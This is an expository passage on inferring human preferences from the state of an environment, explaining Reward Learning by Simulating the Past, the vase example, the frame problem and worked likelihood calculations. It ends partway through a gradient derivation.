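# Inferring human preferences from the state of an environment people have already shaped

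## The idea and the concepts it needs

Learning preferences from the state of the world is a technique in artificial intelligence for inferring what people want from how they have left their surroundings. A robot using it needs no recording of anyone at work and no extra instructions. It looks at a single arrangement of a room, infers what someone who left it that way would have wanted, and uses the answer as evidence about what to do and what to leave alone. The technique is meant mostly to fix a familiar problem with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. Such a system ignores anything the reward doesn't measure.

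In the standard example, a woman called Alice asks her household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and she forgets to add that it must survive. If her request becomes a reward function (a rule that scores states of the room) that gives points only for being at the purple door, the best plan is to go straight through the vase. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the robot has evidence besides Alice's words. She has been using this room for some time, and the vase is still in one piece even though it breaks easily. Relatively few ways of moving about the room would have left it intact.

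Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) consider the alternatives in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a blog post about the same work. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it by now. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The remaining explanation is that she cares about the vase and has been walking round it. This inference is uncertain because a careless person could have missed the vase by luck, and much of the mathematics in this field is used to calculate how likely that is.

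The vase illustrates a general claim. Shah and colleagues argue that when a robot arrives in a place where people have been acting, "the state of the environment is already optimized for what humans want". The inference requires less than "optimized" suggests. It requires that people act on their preferences, however imperfectly, and that the results are still there when the robot arrives. It cannot recover preferences about things that people's choices have not influenced.

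Part of this idea predates the 2019 paper. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already used the example of a robot that knocks over a vase of water in its path while moving a box. They observed that the environment is "already pretty good according to our preferences", so a random change is more likely to harm than help. They took this as a general reason for caution about side effects, meaning changes that a robot causes and its reward does not cover. Shah and colleagues seek more specific guidance. If people made the environment good, its details should show which changes they would mind, and a robot that knew this could be careful with the vase without avoiding harmless changes.

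The 2019 paper came out of UC Berkeley and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations. It openly makes unrealistic assumptions in order to show the potential of an observation. It turns that observation into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, and tests it in small artificial worlds. Shah (2020) developed the idea at length in his Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. From a theoretical analysis in the dissertation, he concludes that the method is particularly well suited to finding what should not be changed, which is also what people are likely to forget to specify.

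### Why people leave such wishes unsaid

Designers often omit preferences for things to stay the same. Shah and Krasheninnikov attribute this to people being used to having such preferences satisfied, and to there being a great many of them. When people list chores, they think of what they want changed in the house, such as a dirty floor, and not of what they want kept as it is, such as an unbroken vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov's example is a robot waiter that earns one point for every dish it serves, with earlier points worth more so that it hurries. It might track dirt and oil across clean furniture, or knock over the wine cabinet on its way to the table. Adding a penalty for each of these is easy once somebody has thought of it. Amodei and colleagues make the same point with the example of a vase. A designer can always penalise breaking it, but there are many other things a robot could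 damage, from the walls of the room to the electrical sockets.

Lawyers and economists have met the same difficulty in contracts between people. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract lists no exceptions, but the parties presumably did not intend delivery to be due after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment to be due for rotten peas. People fail to foresee every circumstance, and writing down even the ones they foresee takes time and money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in reward functions are likewise routine and largely unavoidable, so better drafting alone will not close them. Human contracts work anyway because law and culture supply the missing terms. A room that people have arranged can be seen as another, fairly concrete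 place to look for missing terms.

People also leave wishes unsaid when they believe that any way of reaching the goal will fulfil them. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) treats these wishes as "bottleneck states", which lie on every path to the goal in the user's picture of the task. Someone who thinks that every route to the laboratory passes the front desk may not bother to ask a robot to sign in there, but a robot that knows of a back entrance may skip the desk. In that paper, the robot asks the user when it cannot reach such a state. This is reasonable for a handful of candidate states, but it would be tiresome for the user if the robot had to learn about every object in a house this way.

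### The frame problem

Shah and colleagues compare the forgotten vase to the frame problem, a puzzle in artificial intelligence that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969. *The Frame Problem Today*, a 1986 workshop abstract, describes it as the problem of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the problem with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. If someone paints a red object in the house blue and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden. From these two rules alone, classical logic yields that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms"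 stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so $M$ actions and $N$ properties require almost $M \times N$ such axioms. Ten actions and a hundred properties would require nearly a thousand.

Reward functions are lopsided in the same way. The task takes a line to write down, but the list of things to leave unchanged has no clear end. A preference on that list, such as not breaking vases, is a frame condition, which applies whatever the task is.

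The analogy is limited because McCarthy and Hayes wanted to derive what does stay the same, which is a question of fact. According to the encyclopedia, logicians have more or less solved the technical version of that problem. They did so by formalising a default that things stay put unless there is reason to think otherwise. Alice's robot can already predict that the short path ends with a broken vase, but it has no information that this is bad, and better prediction won't supply it. The default could be copied into the reward by penalising all change, which is roughly what impact penalties do, but this would also discourage the robot from making changes that people would welcome.

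### Describing the room, the reward and the person

To turn the story into a calculation, Shah and colleagues describe the room as a *Markov decision process*, a standard way of writing down a situation in which someone acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the chosen action, a reward for each state, and the number of steps to plan for. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In Alice's room, a state specifies where the walker is and whether the vase is whole, and an action is a step in some direction. Stepping onto the vase's square breaks the vase, and no action repairs it.

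In this literature, time steps are numbered so that the robot arrives at step 0. The robot finds the *observed state*, $s_0$. Alice began acting $T$ steps earlier, from the *starting state* $s_{-T}$, and $T$ is called the *horizon*.

*Features* are the measured properties of a state on which the reward may depend. For the vase room they are the number of broken vases, whether the walker is standing on a carpet, and whether the walker is at each of the doors. A reward *linear in features* multiplies each of these by a weight and adds up the results:

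$$r(s;\theta) = \theta^{T} f(s)$$

$f(s)$ is the list of feature values and $\theta$ is the list of weights. The raised $T$ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results summed. Alice's request becomes the specified reward, which puts a weight of 1 on being at the purple door and 0 on everything else. Broken vases get a weight of 0 only because Alice forgot to mention them.

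An invented example shows the effect of giving broken vases zero weight. It scores the room at ten successive moments. The short path breaks the vase at the third moment and reaches the door at the fifth, which leaves six moments at the door. The detour around the vase takes two steps longer and leaves four. The specified reward therefore gives 6 to the short path and 4 to the detour. If broken vases have a weight of −1 instead, the short path loses 8 points because the vase is broken for eight of the ten moments. Its total falls to −2, and the detour wins. Any penalty greater than a quarter of a point per moment has the same result, so the robot does not need to know exactly how much Alice values her vase. This is encouraging for attempts to infer the weight from indirect evidence.

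Inferring it requires some assumption about how a person's preferences show in what she does. If people always chose the best option, a single slip would rule out the true explanation of their behaviour. The usual assumption is therefore that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*: better options are exponentially more probable, but worse ones remain possible. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, in the simplest case, as

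$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. With $\beta = 1$ and two options, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the better one barely more likely than a coin toss, about 52 per cent. A difference of 5 takes it above 99 per cent. Such a person is careless about trifles and reliable when much is at stake, which is at least a recognisable sort of person. Shah and colleagues apply the rule to each step and compare actions by the total reward that each can be expected to lead to.

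*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses this reasoning. It starts from behaviour, usually demonstrations (step-by-step recordings of what a person did), and looks for the reward that best accounts for it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Suppose Alice crosses the room to her own door, the invented scores above apply to her too, and a camera shows her taking the detour. If she does not care about the vase, the detour is worth 4 to her and the short path 6, so she takes the detour about 12 per cent of the time. If each moment with a broken vase counts as −1 for her, she takes it more than 99 per cent of the time. The detour is therefore roughly eight times as likely if she cares about the vase, which is evidence that she does.

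Without the camera, an intact vase still shows that she went round it if those are the only two paths, so the odds are the same. If she has crossed the room three times, choosing independently each time, the odds rise to nearly six hundred to one, which is why it matters that she has long used the room. Real rooms allow far more than two paths, so a robot that sees only the result has to weigh all the histories that could have led to it.

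### What a robot can and cannot read off a room

A clean floor, like the vase, is something to protect. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's dining room example, people who didn't care about dirt would at some point have walked around in dirty shoes, so the spotless floor is evidence that somebody cares.

The state of an environment can also suggest a task. If a basket full of apples stands near an apple tree, someone picked the apples and put them there, so the robot can reasonably infer that Alice wants apples harvested. Jeon and colleagues give a similar example of shoes that somebody has lined up at an entrance. This kind of inference doesn't settle whether a robot should take up a job that nobody gave it.

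In both cases the clue is effort. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most people would immediately move more carefully, even if they had never seen one before, and evolution is unlikely to have prepared them for it. They can tell that someone built it and that nobody would put so much effort into something they didn't care about.

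Effort is easy to see in a house of cards or a basket of apples, but Alice left no mark by walking around the vase. The robot can infer her effort only if it knows how the world works, in particular that vases break when stepped on and do not mend. An intact cast-iron doorstop in the same spot would be no evidence of care, because it would have survived even if she had stepped on it. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the robot has a correct model of the room from the start. They call this assumption unrealistic, but without it the robot could hardly tell what people brought about from what would have happened anyway.

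In the figure that opens the 2019 paper, Alice's room has carpets as well as a vase, and the carpets look the same whether or not she has walked on them. In terms of the earlier odds, the observed state is equally probable whether she avoids carpets or likes them, so the ratio is one to one and the robot's belief about her taste in carpets doesn't change. Similarly, Shah and Krasheninnikov note that a vase gathers dust under nearly any preferences Alice might have, because dust needs no effort from her, so the robot should not conclude that she likes dusty vases. A recording of Alice walking around a carpet that lay on her shortest path would have been evidence about her taste in carpets, but the finished room contains no such evidence.

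## How a state differs from rewards, demonstrations and comparisons as evidence

A robot with no recording of Alice's walk could learn her preference about the carpet in other ways. She could write it into the reward function, choose between two routes the robot proposes, push the robot off the carpet, or press a button when she approves of what it did. Each method takes some of her time and gives the robot a different record. The table compares these methods with observing the state.

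| Evidence | What the person does | What the robot records | Cost to the person | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward function | Writes a rule that scores states | The rule | Foresight, and skill at putting wishes into numbers | Whatever the writer forgot |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | Every state and action, in order | Being able to do the task, and doing it | What the person would do in situations that never came up |
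| Comparison | Looks at two behaviours and picks one | Both behaviours and the choice | Little each time, but robots usually need many | Anything on which the two behaviours agree |
| Correction | Interrupts the robot and redirects it | The robot's plan, the moment of interruption and the new behaviour | Watching the robot and stepping in | Whether the new behaviour is ideal or merely acceptable |
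| Approval signal | Presses a button or gives a score | The robot's behaviour and the score | Watching, and judging consistently | What would have been better |
| Observed state | Goes about her life | One arrangement of the room | Nothing extra | The actions, their order and the alternatives she rejected |

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people can judge behaviour without being able to do the task themselves, but their judgements often carry less information than a demonstration would. Scores are hard to give because the person has no second behaviour to compare with and must keep to the same standard throughout.

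The amount of feedback can also be large. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They used datasets of 10,000 items in ten simulated environments, mostly of walking robots and road traffic. Feedback about groups of situations generally worked best, although demonstrations did better in an environment with a swimming robot. In some environments, training on the learned rewards worked much less well than training on the true reward. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward, so the results show how useful each kind is to a learner, but not how much of it people would be willing to give. Alice's room is a single item, but the learner only has to infer a few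 weights from it, whereas Metz and colleagues were fitting neural networks.

All six kinds are explicit, meaning that the person intends to inform the robot. The observed state is implicit, because Alice arranged her room for her own purposes. The survey concludes that, in general, explicit feedback is easiest to learn from, while implicit feedback is often much more plentiful. It also draws on Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan's distinction between people who are teaching and people who are simply pursuing what they want. Someone demonstrating for a robot might take an exaggerated detour round the vase so that the robot notices. Alice did not know a robot was coming, so the robot can take her behaviour at face value, but she also had no reason to make her preferences clear.

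### What the robot loses when it sees only the result

Suppose the robot finds a chair in front of the bookcase. Alice may like to sit there, or she may have stood on the chair to reach the top shelf and forgotten to put it back. The room looks the same in both cases, but a recording would show whether she sat in the chair or climbed on it, took a book and walked off.

A state also doesn't show the alternatives. A comparison includes the rejected behaviour, but a robot that sees only a room must work out what other states Alice could have left it in. For this it needs a model of the *dynamics*, the rules by which actions and the passage of time change the state. For example, apples can fall to the ground by themselves, but they end up in a basket only if someone puts them there. A robot that had watched Alice pick the apples would not need to know this, because it would have seen what she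 did.

The observed state is the last frame of the recording a camera would have made of people acting in the environment. A robot that interprets both correctly therefore cannot expect to learn more from the state than from the whole recording. The state is still worth using because the recording usually doesn't exist.

### Goal states and sequences of states

A designer can also give a robot a state as a target, such as a picture of a shelf with everything in its place. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes a desired arrangement of objects among the things a system can treat as human feedback. Shah and colleagues distinguish such a goal state from the observed state, which is where the robot starts and which nobody chose as a target.

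What the robot should do depends on whether it treats the state as a goal or as evidence about Alice's preferences. Suppose it finds two apples in a basket and more on the tree. If this arrangement is the goal, the job is finished and the robot should leave everything alone. If it is evidence about Alice, she has been moving apples from the tree to the basket and would probably like the rest moved too. Similarly, a robot that took the whole room as its goal would have to preserve the dust on the vase, though Alice may never have wanted it there.

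In learning from observation, which is closer to Alice's case, the robot sees the states a person passes through but not the actions. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) gives video frames as an example of such states, and compares the method to how people learn tasks by watching others without knowing which muscles they used. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) add a practical reason for using states alone, which is that an expert's actions are often hard to obtain.

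A demonstration can still be useful without its actions, because the sequence of states remains. The method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) scores pairs of successive states, so the imitator learns to have the same effect on the world as the expert without having to copy each movement. In a small grid, the robot can usually infer the missing action from two successive states, because only one action could connect them. A single observed state contains no such pair. It comes $T$ steps after the starting state, which the robot may not know.

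### Inferring rewards from summaries of behaviour

The general problem is older than the work on Alice's vase. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) consider an observer who sees only a summary of what a person did. In their example, a woman also called Alice can commute by several routes and has preferences about scenery. The question is whether an observer who knows only how long her journey took can infer anything about her preferences.

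How much we can infer about Alice's preferences from the length of her journey depends on the routes available to her. Suppose the motorway takes 25 minutes, and the coast road and the forest road take 40 each. A 40-minute journey is evidence that Alice will give up 15 minutes for a route she likes better than the motorway, but it doesn't show which of the other two she prefers.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski write the summary as a function $\sigma$ that turns a path $\xi$ into an observation, possibly with some randomness. For $N$ observed summaries $\xi_{1\sigma}, \dots, \xi_{N\sigma}$, the likelihood of the reward weights $\theta$ is

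$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{\xi} P(\xi_{i\sigma} \mid \xi)\, P(\xi \mid \theta)$$

The first factor inside the sum is the probability that a path would have produced the summary, and the second is the probability that a person with those weights would have taken the path. The observer adds up the products over all possible paths, then multiplies together the totals for the separate summaries. If there is just one path and $\sigma$ returns its last state, this becomes the robot's problem in Alice's room, and Shah and colleagues describe their method as an instance of it.

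Sometimes only summaries are available because walls block cameras, detailed tracking is expensive, or, as is often the case, databases keep only what somebody thought relevant. An organisation may also release only summaries to protect people's privacy. The technique could undermine that protection, since its purpose is to reconstruct behaviour and preferences that nobody recorded.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tested their approach on grids where a simulated traveller starts at the edge and heads for the centre across different kinds of terrain. The observer knows the starting square and the number of steps, and must infer a weight for how much the traveller dislikes each terrain. On small grids, one method could take every possible path into account. Two faster methods, which simulate a sample of paths instead, recovered the weights about as accurately, and all three did better than random guesses.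 Only the sampling methods were practical on larger grids, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. In one case they plotted, the ratio between two weights was clear, but their overall size was uncertain.

They also used real data from people looking for an item in a drop-down menu. They fitted the model to how long each search took and whether the item was there. It predicted average times close to the measured ones, at 980 milliseconds against 970 when the item was present and 430 against 470 when it was absent. It was less accurate about eye movements, which were not used in the fitting. When the item was present, the model predicted 3.1 jumps of the eye per search and people made 2.2. When it was absent, the model predicted 1.4 and people made 1.9. So a model can match a summary while being wrong about the steps behind it, and a robot reconstructing Alice's past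 from her room could make the same kind of mistake.

If Alice's robot can see the whole room, it has the exact value of $\sigma$, whereas an observer who doesn't know $\sigma$ would first have to estimate it. But the robot has only one summary of one past, while the tests used sets of many journeys.

### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon and colleagues put the entries in the table into a common form, which they call *reward-rational choice*. The previous section used their rule that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability. To apply the rule to any kind of feedback, the robot needs to know which options the person had and what each option means for behaviour.

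The second is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour, and much of what people give a robot is not behaviour. It makes no sense to ask how much reward the sentence "Do not go into the water" earns. A *grounding function* $\psi$ therefore maps every option to a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The sentence about the water maps to all the trajectories that stay dry. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, the probability that a person with reward function $r$ chooses option $c$ is

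$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

The expression after $\beta$ is the expected reward of the trajectories the option maps to. As before, $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

For a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown, and the grounding maps each option to itself. The grounding does the same for a demonstration, but the options are all the trajectories the person could have performed. The robot has to assume what these are, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can spoil the inference. For an approval signal, the options are reward and punishment. The grounding maps reward to what the robot did and punishment to what the person had expected it to do, because studies have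 found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations.

For the observed state, the options are all the states the room could be in after Alice has acted. Each state maps to a uniform distribution over the human trajectories that begin $T$ steps before the robot arrives and end in that state. An intact vase therefore represents all the paths Alice could have taken without breaking it, treated as equally likely.

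Shah and colleagues instead apply the choice rule to Alice's actions, then add up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed state. The two formulas can give quite different answers, though Jeon and colleagues call theirs almost the same. Suppose there are ten routes across a room, equally good except that nine break the vase. An Alice who doesn't care about the vase leaves it intact 10 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, an Alice who cares, and loses 5 points if it breaks, leaves it intact about 94 per cent of the time. The intact vase therefore favours caring by about nine to one. In the version by Jeon and colleagues, Alice chooses between two states, "intact" and "broken". If she doesn't care, she picks each half the time, however many routes lead there. If she cares, she picks "intact" 99 per cent of the time, so the intact vase favours caring by only about two to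 one.

The original version seems closer to what happens, since Alice chose a route and the state resulted from it. Jeon and colleagues' version treats her as choosing a state and receiving a random route that leads to it. However, their version gives a state the same mathematical form as a demonstration or a correction, so a robot can combine them.

The common form also makes it easier to see what each kind of feedback is evidence about. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has a goal and a rug, and three unknown weights: for being on the rug, for getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. They assume in this example that people are perfectly rational, so each piece of feedback rules out some weights completely. If a person prefers a route round the rug to one over it, that comparison rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug. It gives no evidence about the goal,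 because both routes end there. A demonstration is evidence about the goal, because the person could have gone elsewhere. The observed state, in their version, narrows the possibilities about as much as a correction or the instruction to avoid the rug. This rug shows dirt, unlike the carpets in Alice's room, so a clean one is evidence that people have walked round it.

### How far each kind can narrow the reward

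In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure how much demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops narrow the region of possible reward weights. They also assume perfect rationality. With only five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations left the smallest region and emergency stops the largest. One demonstration implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, whereas one piece of any other kind of feedback supplies a single inequality.

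With unlimited feedback the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest region. Demonstrations only compare the best behaviour with the rest, but comparisons can also rank two bad behaviours. Larian and colleagues did not include observed states. Since a state results from what a person did, it presumably shares demonstrations' inability to rank bad behaviours. Alice's tidy room, for example, is poor evidence about which of two messes she would mind less.

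Their other result is that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, if no two trajectories there differ in some respect that matters elsewhere. In one pair of grids with the same features and the same true reward, weights learned in the first layout transferred to the second, but weights learned in the second could fail in the first. They propose that a teacher choose several informative environments, but no teacher chose Alice's room for what a robot could learn there. In their grid experiments, a method that chose informative layouts needed between four and seven on average, and the resulting rewards led to optimal behaviour in layouts it had never used. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random did much worse.

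### What robots now learn from corrections and brain signals

Recent work on corrections uses information about timing, which a finished room lacks. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) start from the observation that people reveal something by when they interrupt a robot as well as by how they redirect it. Their data are 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up objects and put them down. They turn each correction into two sets of comparisons. For the first, they assume that the new movement is better than the one it replaced. For the second, they assume that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse in the person's eyes until the interruption.

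The first sort of comparison was particularly good for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, and the second was best for predicting when the person would step in. Combining them worked well for both, including for people whose corrections the system had not trained on. Predictions of timing mostly got worse when Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the sequence of estimated values, so the order of events carried information. These are tests of inference, and the two researchers have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

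Other researchers try to collect feedback without people having to intervene. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, use scalp electrodes to detect the brain's involuntary response when a person notices an error. A neural network estimates the probability $p$ that this response has occurred, and the robot receives a reward of $1 - p$ on top of rewards for the task itself. In the last third of training, a simulated arm that had to move a can past obstacles succeeded 39 per cent of the time. It never succeeded without the brain signal, and succeeded 54 per cent of the time with a detailed hand-written reward. Results varied widely between runs. The brain signals came from earlier recordings of 12 people watching a real robot, so these results don't show how well the method works live.

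Brain responses to a robot's behavior, like the state of a room, are implicit evidence of a person's preferences and take no deliberate effort. But the person has to wear electrodes and keep watching. The response also comes only after the robot has done something that looks wrong, whereas the robot can see an intact vase before it makes its first move.

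## Computing a reward function from one observed state

A robot can infer reward weights from a finished room using Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). RLSP takes one candidate reward function at a time and calculates how Alice would have behaved under it and how probable the observed state would then have been. It adjusts the weights to make that state more probable and repeats until they settle. Shah and colleagues adapted RLSP from an existing method for learning from demonstrations, and most of the new mathematics compensates for having no recording of Alice's actions.

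In a small invented example, a vase stands on Alice's route, and she makes $T$ passes before the robot arrives. On each pass she walks either through the vase, which breaks it permanently, or around it. The vase is intact at the start, and once it is broken she can still take either path. The only feature is the number of broken vases, so each state with a broken vase scores $w$ and every other state scores 0. The robot finds the vase intact and has to estimate $w$, where $w = 0$ means Alice doesn't care whether the vase is broken and $w = -2$ means she prefers it intact.

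### How Alice would behave under a given reward

Alice makes a series of Boltzmann-rational choices, and breaking the vase today affects every later state. The robot therefore needs a value for each action that includes its consequences. RLSP computes these values backwards from the last step with the *soft Bellman equations*:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s;\theta) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q_t(s,a)\right)$$

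$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\left(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\right)$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. It equals the reward for $s$ plus the expected value of the next state, using the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ from the robot's model of the room. $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ is the probability that Alice chooses $a$, and $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in $s$ before she chooses. $V_t(s)$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the $Q$ values, a softened version of the maximum used in ordinary planning. It is close to the largest $Q$ value when one action is much better than the rest, and noticeably above it when several are about equally good. The rationality parameter $\beta$ does not appear because RLSP fixes it at 1, so larger weights represent a more reliable Alice.

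With two passes and $w = -2$, the intact room is worth 0 at step 0 and the broken one −2. (The full equations add the same constant to both for whatever Alice does next, and it cancels.) At step −1, if the vase is still whole, going around is worth 0 and going through is worth −2, so Alice goes around with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. The softened maximum of the two values is 0.13. If the vase is already broken, both paths are worth −4 and the softened maximum is −3.31. At step −2, going around is therefore worth 0.13 and going through −3.31, so she goes around with probability 0.97. The probability that the vase survives both passes is 0.97 × 0.88, or 0.85.

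Alice is less careful on the second pass because breaking the vase then leads to one bad state instead of two. In the equations, her plans end when the robot arrives, which is slightly odd because someone who expects to go on living in the room has no reason to relax just before then.

### Where the model of Alice comes from

The softened equations are due to Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They looked for the least committed model of behaviour that fits a set of demonstrations. Many policies (rules that give each action a probability in each state) have the same expected feature totals as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the most randomness left in its actions, which they measure by the causal entropy:

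$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \ln \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The solution has the form of the softened equations, and fitting the weights $\theta$ to demonstrations with this model is called maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. "Causal" means that each choice depends only on what the person could know at the time. This matters when the world is unpredictable. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the ordinary entropy of a whole trajectory also counts the randomness of the world, so a model that maximized it would lean towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. In the vase example, each action has only one possible outcome, so both kinds of entropy lead to the same model, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

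Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on a simulated helicopter, training it on five deliberately noisy attempts to hover, each lasting 100 time steps. An earlier method looked for a reward function under which such flights would be optimal, and did badly because none fitted. The maximum causal entropy method produced a controller at least as good as the demonstrations. This supports allowing for mistakes, although these mistakes were randomly generated, and people's mistakes are probably more systematic.

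Economists use almost the same equations for a different reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys models in which a person always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a momentary component that the observer can't see. If these hidden components follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities match those of the maximum causal entropy model. So if Alice sometimes walks through a vase she likes, she may be in a hurry at those times rather than clumsy, but the robot's inference is the same in both cases.

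### Adding up the pasts that nobody saw

Once the robot has a policy for Alice, it can calculate the probability of any complete history. A trajectory $\tau$ that begins in $s_{-T}$ and ends in $s_0$ has probability

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The robot multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability of each of Alice's choices and the probability of each of the results. With a recording, it would stop there and look for the $\theta$ that makes this number largest. RLSP has only the last state, so it adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that end there:

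$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

In the vase example, only one past ends with an intact vase, the one in which Alice goes around every time. It has a total reward of 0 and therefore a weight of $e^0 = 1$. The other pasts break the vase at some point. Suppose that $j$ of the states are broken by the end. The breaking pass fixes the first of these, and on each of the remaining $j-1$ passes Alice can take either path, so $2^{j-1}$ pasts have exactly $j$ broken states, each with weight $e^{jw}$. The probability of finding the vase intact is its own weight divided by the total:

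$$p(\text{intact} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{T} 2^{j-1} e^{jw}}$$

The last column below gives the probability the robot assigns to Alice minding ($w = -2$) rather than not caring ($w = 0$), if it considered the two equally likely before looking.

| Passes | Probability of an intact vase if $w = 0$ | Probability of an intact vase if $w = -2$ | Likelihood ratio | Belief that she minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
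| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.84 | about 860 | 99.9% |

Nearly all the change is in the $w = 0$ column. Each extra pass halves the chance that an indifferent Alice leaves the vase whole, but hardly changes the chance for an Alice who minds breaking it.

An intact vase in a long-used room can make it nearly certain that Alice minds the vase being broken, but it is much weaker evidence of how much she minds. After ten passes, an Alice with $w = -5$ leaves the vase intact 99 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for $w = -2$, so the intact vase favours −5 over −2 by only about 1.2 to one.

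The figure of 860 also depends on how the robot's model lists Alice's actions. Suppose the model gives her two ways of crossing while the vase is whole but only one after it breaks, because there is nothing left to go around. There is then one past for each possible value of $j$, and an indifferent Alice leaves the vase whole after ten passes with probability 1/11. The likelihood ratio falls from 860 to about 9.5, although nothing about Alice's wishes or the vase has changed. It falls because the model, as Gleave and Toyer put it, treats a person as maximizing reward plus a bonus for randomizing between actions. Alice has a choice to make only while the vase is whole, so the bonus makes even an indifferent Alice go around it on the first pass with probability 10/11. Both ratios are evidence that Alice wants the vase intact, but their apparent precision warrants caution.

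The formula of Jeon and colleagues averages over pasts instead of counting them, so extra passes add little evidence. Their version leaves the starting state open, but here the vase starts intact to keep the comparison fair. With two passes, one past leaves the vase intact, with a total of 0. Three leave it broken, with totals of $w$, $2w$ and $2w$ and an average of $5w/3$. With $\beta = 1$, an Alice with $w = -2$ picks "intact" 97 per cent of the time and an indifferent Alice 50 per cent, a ratio of about 1.9, compared with 3.4 for RLSP. The ratio can never exceed 2, even after a thousand passes. Averaging keeps arbitrary ways of listing actions from affecting the answer, but it also discards the evidence that builds up over many passes, which seems too much to give up.

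### Finding better weights

With one unknown weight, the robot could try many values of $w$ and keep the best. A realistic reward has more weights, so RLSP uses gradient ascent. It calculates how $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ changes with each weight, adjusts the weights slightly to increase it, and repeats.

Start with the easier case, a full recording. Ziebart and colleagues showed that the gradient is the feature totals in the demonstrations minus the totals expected under the current weights. If Alice broke fewer vases than the current reward function predicts, the weight on broken vases should go down. In practice this works on average over many demonstrations. A single trajectory can mislead, because part of what happened in it was luck. Shah and colleagues therefore derive an exact gradient for one trajectory:

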